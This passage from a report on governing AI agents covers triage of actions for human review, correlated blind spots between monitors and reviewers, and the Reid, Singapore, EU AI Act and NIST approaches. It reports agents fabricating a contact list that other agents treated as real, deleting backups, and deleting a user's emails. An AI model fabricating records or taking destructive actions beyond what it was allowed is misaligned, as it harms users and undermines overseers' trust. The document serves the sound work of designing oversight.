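If each review takes two minutes, reviewing every action would take about 67 hours a day, or the full-time work of more than eight people. Reviewing only the 20 serious actions would take 40 minutes.

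| Actions | Number a day | Control before the action | Control after the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible and logged | 1,980 | Limits on the files and accounts the agent can reach | Monitor, random sample and rollback |
| Costly | 18 | Spending limit, then approval | Comparison with the bank statement |
| Irreversible | 2 | Approval by someone who opens the file and checks the recipient | Only repair of the damage |

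Checking a random sample of 20 reversible actions would add another 40 minutes. With 80 minutes of review a day, the firm would see every serious action and learn about common faults in the rest.

The scheme works because serious actions are rare. If the agent also sent 400 emails a day to customers, reviewing each day's emails would take more than 13 hours, and nobody could recall them once sent. The firm could restrict the agent to approved templates, hold the emails while software checks them, or leave the job to people.

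Reid and colleagues similarly recommend letting software handle low-risk, reversible actions while people review those that are high-impact, irreversible, new or uncertain, or that affect someone outside the organisation. They also advise setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long requests wait and how many planted errors the reviewer catches. When the load exceeds the maximum, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

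### Sorting mistakes and small steps

The scheme depends above all on the firm sorting the actions correctly. In a year of 250 working days, the agent takes 5,000 serious actions, 500 of them irreversible. If sorting software mistakes 1 per cent of the serious actions for routine ones, 50 go unreviewed, five of them irreversible. If it mistakes 1 per cent of the routine actions for serious ones, the reviewer gets about 20 extra requests a day and her work doubles to 80 minutes. The firm should therefore prefer the second mistake, but only until the extra requests tire the reviewer.

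The agent shouldn't decide which of its own actions are reversible, because it may misjudge them the same way it misjudged the task. Ordinary software can apply simple rules to the tool call instead, such as treating every message to an outside address as irreversible. But some actions are hard to classify without knowing how the firm's systems work. Deleting a database is reversible if a backup survives, but at PocketOS the same command deleted the backups too. The scheme also assumes that the log is accurate, that someone has tested the undo, and that someone will notice a mistake while the undo still works.

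Even correct sorting can miss harm that builds up in small steps. Suppose the agent copies customers' records into a shared folder on Monday and gives the firm's outside accountant access to it on Tuesday. The firm can delete the copy and withdraw access, so both actions seem reversible. But if the accountant's computer downloads the folder automatically, the firm has disclosed the records and can't get them back on its own.

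Reid and colleagues consider the organisation's boundary especially important. Once an agent has made a commitment to another organisation or sent it data, reversing the action takes the other side's cooperation, a contractual dispute or a legal claim. The firm could therefore require approval for any step that lets information out, including a change to someone's access. Software should also keep running totals and check the combined effect of recent steps, since a rule applied to one action at a time would allow both Monday's and Tuesday's actions.

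### Why layers help less than they seem to

A firm might put several checks on its most serious actions. Suppose a monitor and a human reviewer each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions. The chance that both miss the same one is

*P*(both miss) = *P*(monitor misses) × *P*(reviewer misses, given that the monitor missed).

If their errors are independent, the second factor is also 10 per cent, and together they miss only 1 per cent. If they share all their blind spots, the second factor is 100 per cent, so they miss 10 per cent and the reviewer adds nothing. For cases in between, the share missed by both is

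*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the miss rate of each check and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses.

| Correlation between misses | Harmful actions missed by both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the harm that gets through. Adding more checks may not help much. Suppose 5 per cent of harmful actions escape every check, and each check also independently misses some of the rest, so that each misses 10 per cent in total. Two checks together would then miss about 5.3 per cent, and three about 5.0 per cent. Adding more checks of this kind would never bring the figure below 5 per cent.

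Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and others of more than 350 models. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If a question had three equally tempting wrong answers, independent errors would match only a third of the time. The 60 per cent can't be used directly in the formula above, because it doesn't measure how often one model is wrong when another is. People can also miss the same things as software. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, the commands that the classifier missed were the ones that testers were least likely to catch.

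Checks by models from different companies may not be independent if the models rely on the same information. In the AI Village, a public experiment that Reid and colleagues describe, agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and one of Anthropic's Claude models created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

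Layers are more likely to be independent if they work in different ways. A monitor and a reviewer who both read the agent's description of a payment can both miss what the description omits, whereas a spending limit doesn't use the description. Some pairs of controls provide only one chance to prevent harm. For example, someone has to notice a bad action before they can roll it back, so if only a monitor would alert them, the rollback is useless whenever the monitor fails.

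A firm can estimate how often its checks miss the same harmful actions by planting some and recording which ones each check catches. If it plants 200 and each of two checks misses 20, about two should get past both checks if they are independent. If 12 get past both, the checks share many of their blind spots, even though each catches 90% of the planted actions.

### What two frameworks recommend

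The framework by Reid and colleagues groups agents by who governs them. One organisation may govern every agent in a system, several organisations may deploy agents under shared rules, or agents may meet on the open internet, where nobody is in charge. An organisation can do less on its own in each case than in the one before. While the office agent works only with the firm's own systems, the firm can log, limit or stop everything. If the agent negotiates with a supplier's agent, the firm can't inspect or stop the supplier's agent, so it needs an agreement with the supplier about records and disputes. The firm may not notice when its agent starts dealing with outside agents, because a customer who used to write their own messages can start using an agent at any time.

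The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. It followed a meeting of researchers, companies and government bodies in May, and sets out ten principles:

- For design: least privilege, traceable identity and auditability.
- For testing and release: validated deployment, resilience to attack, and stability when agents interact.
- For operation: continuous checks on behaviour, the ability to interrupt the agent, legibility and human oversight.

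The two frameworks agree on most of the controls but organise and support them differently.

| | Reid and colleagues | Singapore Consensus companion report |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Depends on who governs the interacting agents | Separate advice for developers, deployers and cloud companies |
| Human review | Serious, irreversible, outside, new or uncertain actions | Depends on risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and can relax as an agent proves reliable |
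| Stopping and undoing | Reviewers can stop agents, withdraw access and roll back | Controls the agent can't tamper with, from slowing it down to shutting it off |
| Main evidence | Research on how agents fail, and talks with companies | Research, company documents, and agreement among companies and governments |
| Main gap | Failures of single agents | Agents that work as built but pursue the wrong goals |

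Neither framework shows how much harm its recommended controls prevent. Reid and colleagues say that their report "does not prescribe specific controls", because the right choice depends on the use and the cost. Much of the research they cite measures failures, such as a study which found that roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination. This is a good reason to look for a remedy, but it doesn't show that the fixed message format they suggest for agents would work.

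When several companies or governments independently adopt the same practice, the Singapore report treats this as a sign of convergence. Convergence shows that a practice is feasible and that informed people consider it sensible, but they may all be wrong in the same way. For example, OpenAI, Amazon and the software company LangChain all built systems in which an agent pauses for a person's approval, yet the report also cites companies' own evidence of approval fatigue.

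The frameworks also differ on what to do when an agent performs well. The Singapore report proposes relaxing approval requirements as the agent proves reliable. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for people so that they keep their skills. In the office example, relaxing approval makes sense for common, reversible actions, because the firm can collect thousands of results in a week. But the agent takes only 500 irreversible actions a year. Even if all 500 go well, its true error rate on them could be as high as 0.6 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, which would mean three irreversible mistakes a year. Dropping approval for these actions would save only four minutes a day.

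### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes several of these controls legal duties. It covers companies that put AI systems on the EU market, even if they are based elsewhere (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But its main duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, and systems for listed uses such as employment, education and law enforcement. An agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk, while an office agent that files documents normally wouldn't be.

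General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their users can give them almost any task. Gardhouse and colleagues report that draft guidelines from the European Commission, published in May 2026, would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. The Act defines a provider as the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's other materials suggest that such uses are feasible. In a 2023 study, before the Act was final, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of 106 uses of AI.

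Three articles matter most for control:

- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.
- Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it.
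- Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, suspend its use if it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

These duties cover parts of all six premises in the argument from transparency to control.

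| Premise | Relevant duty | What the duty leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A record exists | Logs (Articles 12 and 26) | Whether the user can see them |
| 2. It is true and complete | Automatic recording (Article 12) | Whether any reasoning in the log is what led to the action |
| 3. The principal understands it | Understandable systems and trained overseers (Articles 14 and 26) | How anyone can follow a very long trace |
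| 4. In time | Oversight during use and monitoring (Articles 14 and 26) | How soon someone must notice and respond |
| 5. Authority and means | Override, stop button and authority (Articles 14 and 26) | Whether a stop reaches sub-agents and queued jobs |
| 6. Intervening works | A halt "in a safe state" and power to reverse the output (Article 14) | What to do when the agent has done something irreversible |

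Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 assumes people can follow an agent in real time and reverse what it has done, which they often can't. The power to "disregard, override or reverse the output" suits software that gives advice. A manager can ignore a ranking of job applicants, but if an agent has already sent the rejection letters, overriding the ranking won't recall them.

They also think there is a gap between the duties of providers and deployers, because providers must build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take, but the deployer's general duty to follow instructions doesn't clearly extend to setting up complex oversight. A court might read that duty more broadly, as a deployer told to require two people's approval for each payment is hardly following the instructions if it requires none. The gap is more serious when the instructions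 are vague, since a deployer could then comply with very little oversight.

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. According to the National Law Review, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties were due to apply.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
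|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as employment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Gardhouse and colleagues say that a key reason for the postponement was the late technical standards, which would help companies work out what the general wording requires. The delay matters more for agents than for technologies that change more slowly. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, agents would handle tasks about ten times as long by December 2027 as they did a year earlier.

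### Singapore's framework and American standards

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in 2026. It is guidance, so it lacks the legal force of the EU's rules, but its authors wrote it specifically for agents. It asks organisations to set checkpoints for human approval in four situations:

- The decision has high stakes.
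- The action is irreversible.
- The agent behaves unusually.
- The action crosses a boundary that the user has set.

This is close to the scheme for the office agent. The framework explicitly covers irreversible actions, so it deals with premise 6 before the agent acts, when a refusal can still change the outcome. Under the framework, developers should also give each agent only the tools it needs, and organisations should track agents individually so that it is clear who is accountable for each. The agency later applied the framework to OpenClaw, the program that deleted Summer Yue's emails, and recommended running kill switches separately from the agent so that it can't tamper with them.

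The United States is working on mostly voluntary standards for agents. In February 2026, NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports American leadership in international standards bodies, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public to submit information about agent security by 9 March. It also planned sessions with people in finance, health care and education about what makes agents hard to adopt, as Pillsbury reports.

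Some companies that replied to NIST doubted that people could approve every action. Microsoft argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to human reviewers. Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a central weakness. These companies sell agents and benefit from rules that interrupt customers less, but the experiments on approval prompts support their point. A voluntary standard could still bind a company that accepts it in a contract. The office firm, for example, could refuse to buy an agent that doesn't meet the standard.

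### Answering for what one could not prevent

Rules that require human oversight can turn people into what Elish calls "moral crumple zones", held responsible for harm they had little power to prevent. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the companies behind it.

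Suppose the office firm ignores the scheme above and makes an employee, Dana, responsible for approving 200 of the agent's actions a day on top of her usual work. One prompt reads "Send report.csv to the auditor?" and doesn't mention that the file contains customers' bank details. She clicks yes. The log records her name and when she approved the action, but not who wrote the prompt or who decided that one person could handle 200 of them a day. More transparency about the agent's run could therefore make Dana look more responsible without giving her more control.

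The AI Act doesn't directly put Dana in this position, because its duties fall on providers and deployers. If the agent were high-risk, the firm would be liable as a deployer, and Article 26 would require it to give her training and authority. But the firm could meet these requirements on paper and still discipline her when something goes wrong. Her authority to stop the agent is also of little use if she doesn't have time to find out when to stop it.

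Passi and Singh reply that builders and deployers should share responsibility for oversight. Builders could let users click on part of an agent's output and see the steps that produced it. Deployers should decide in advance who may halt an agent, withdraw its passwords or make it repeat a task, and make this oversight part of those people's jobs. Before buying an agent, deployers should secure the right to see its logs after an incident and to have someone independent review it.

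The leak shows how such a division might work. The builder could have made the prompt show that the file contained bank details. The firm could have limited where the agent was allowed to send such data, and given Dana 20 requests a day instead of 200. Dana could have opened the file, but she couldn't have done so for every request and finished her other work. She had to judge every request correctly, while the builder and the firm could each have prevented many similar leaks with one decision.

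When companies share responsibility, each can blame another, which Gardhouse and colleagues call the "many-hands problem". The model, a tool and the deployer's settings may together cause an agent's failure, and each company may lack the information to establish the cause. The amended AI Act helps in one situation, when a company changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. That company then takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must supply documentation, known failure modes and technical access for testing, unless it had clearly said that nobody should adapt its system in this way.

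Sharing responsibility also shouldn't excuse the overseer from everything. If Dana had ignored a clear alert about the file despite having an hour to investigate, it would be fair to hold her responsible, but not if she had missed contents that the prompt didn't show, on her two-hundredth request of the day. Investigators can tell these cases apart only if they know what she saw, how long she had and who decided both. The agent's log may contain the prompt but not the builder's design records or the firm's staffing decisions, so the right to see records after an incident has to cover those too.
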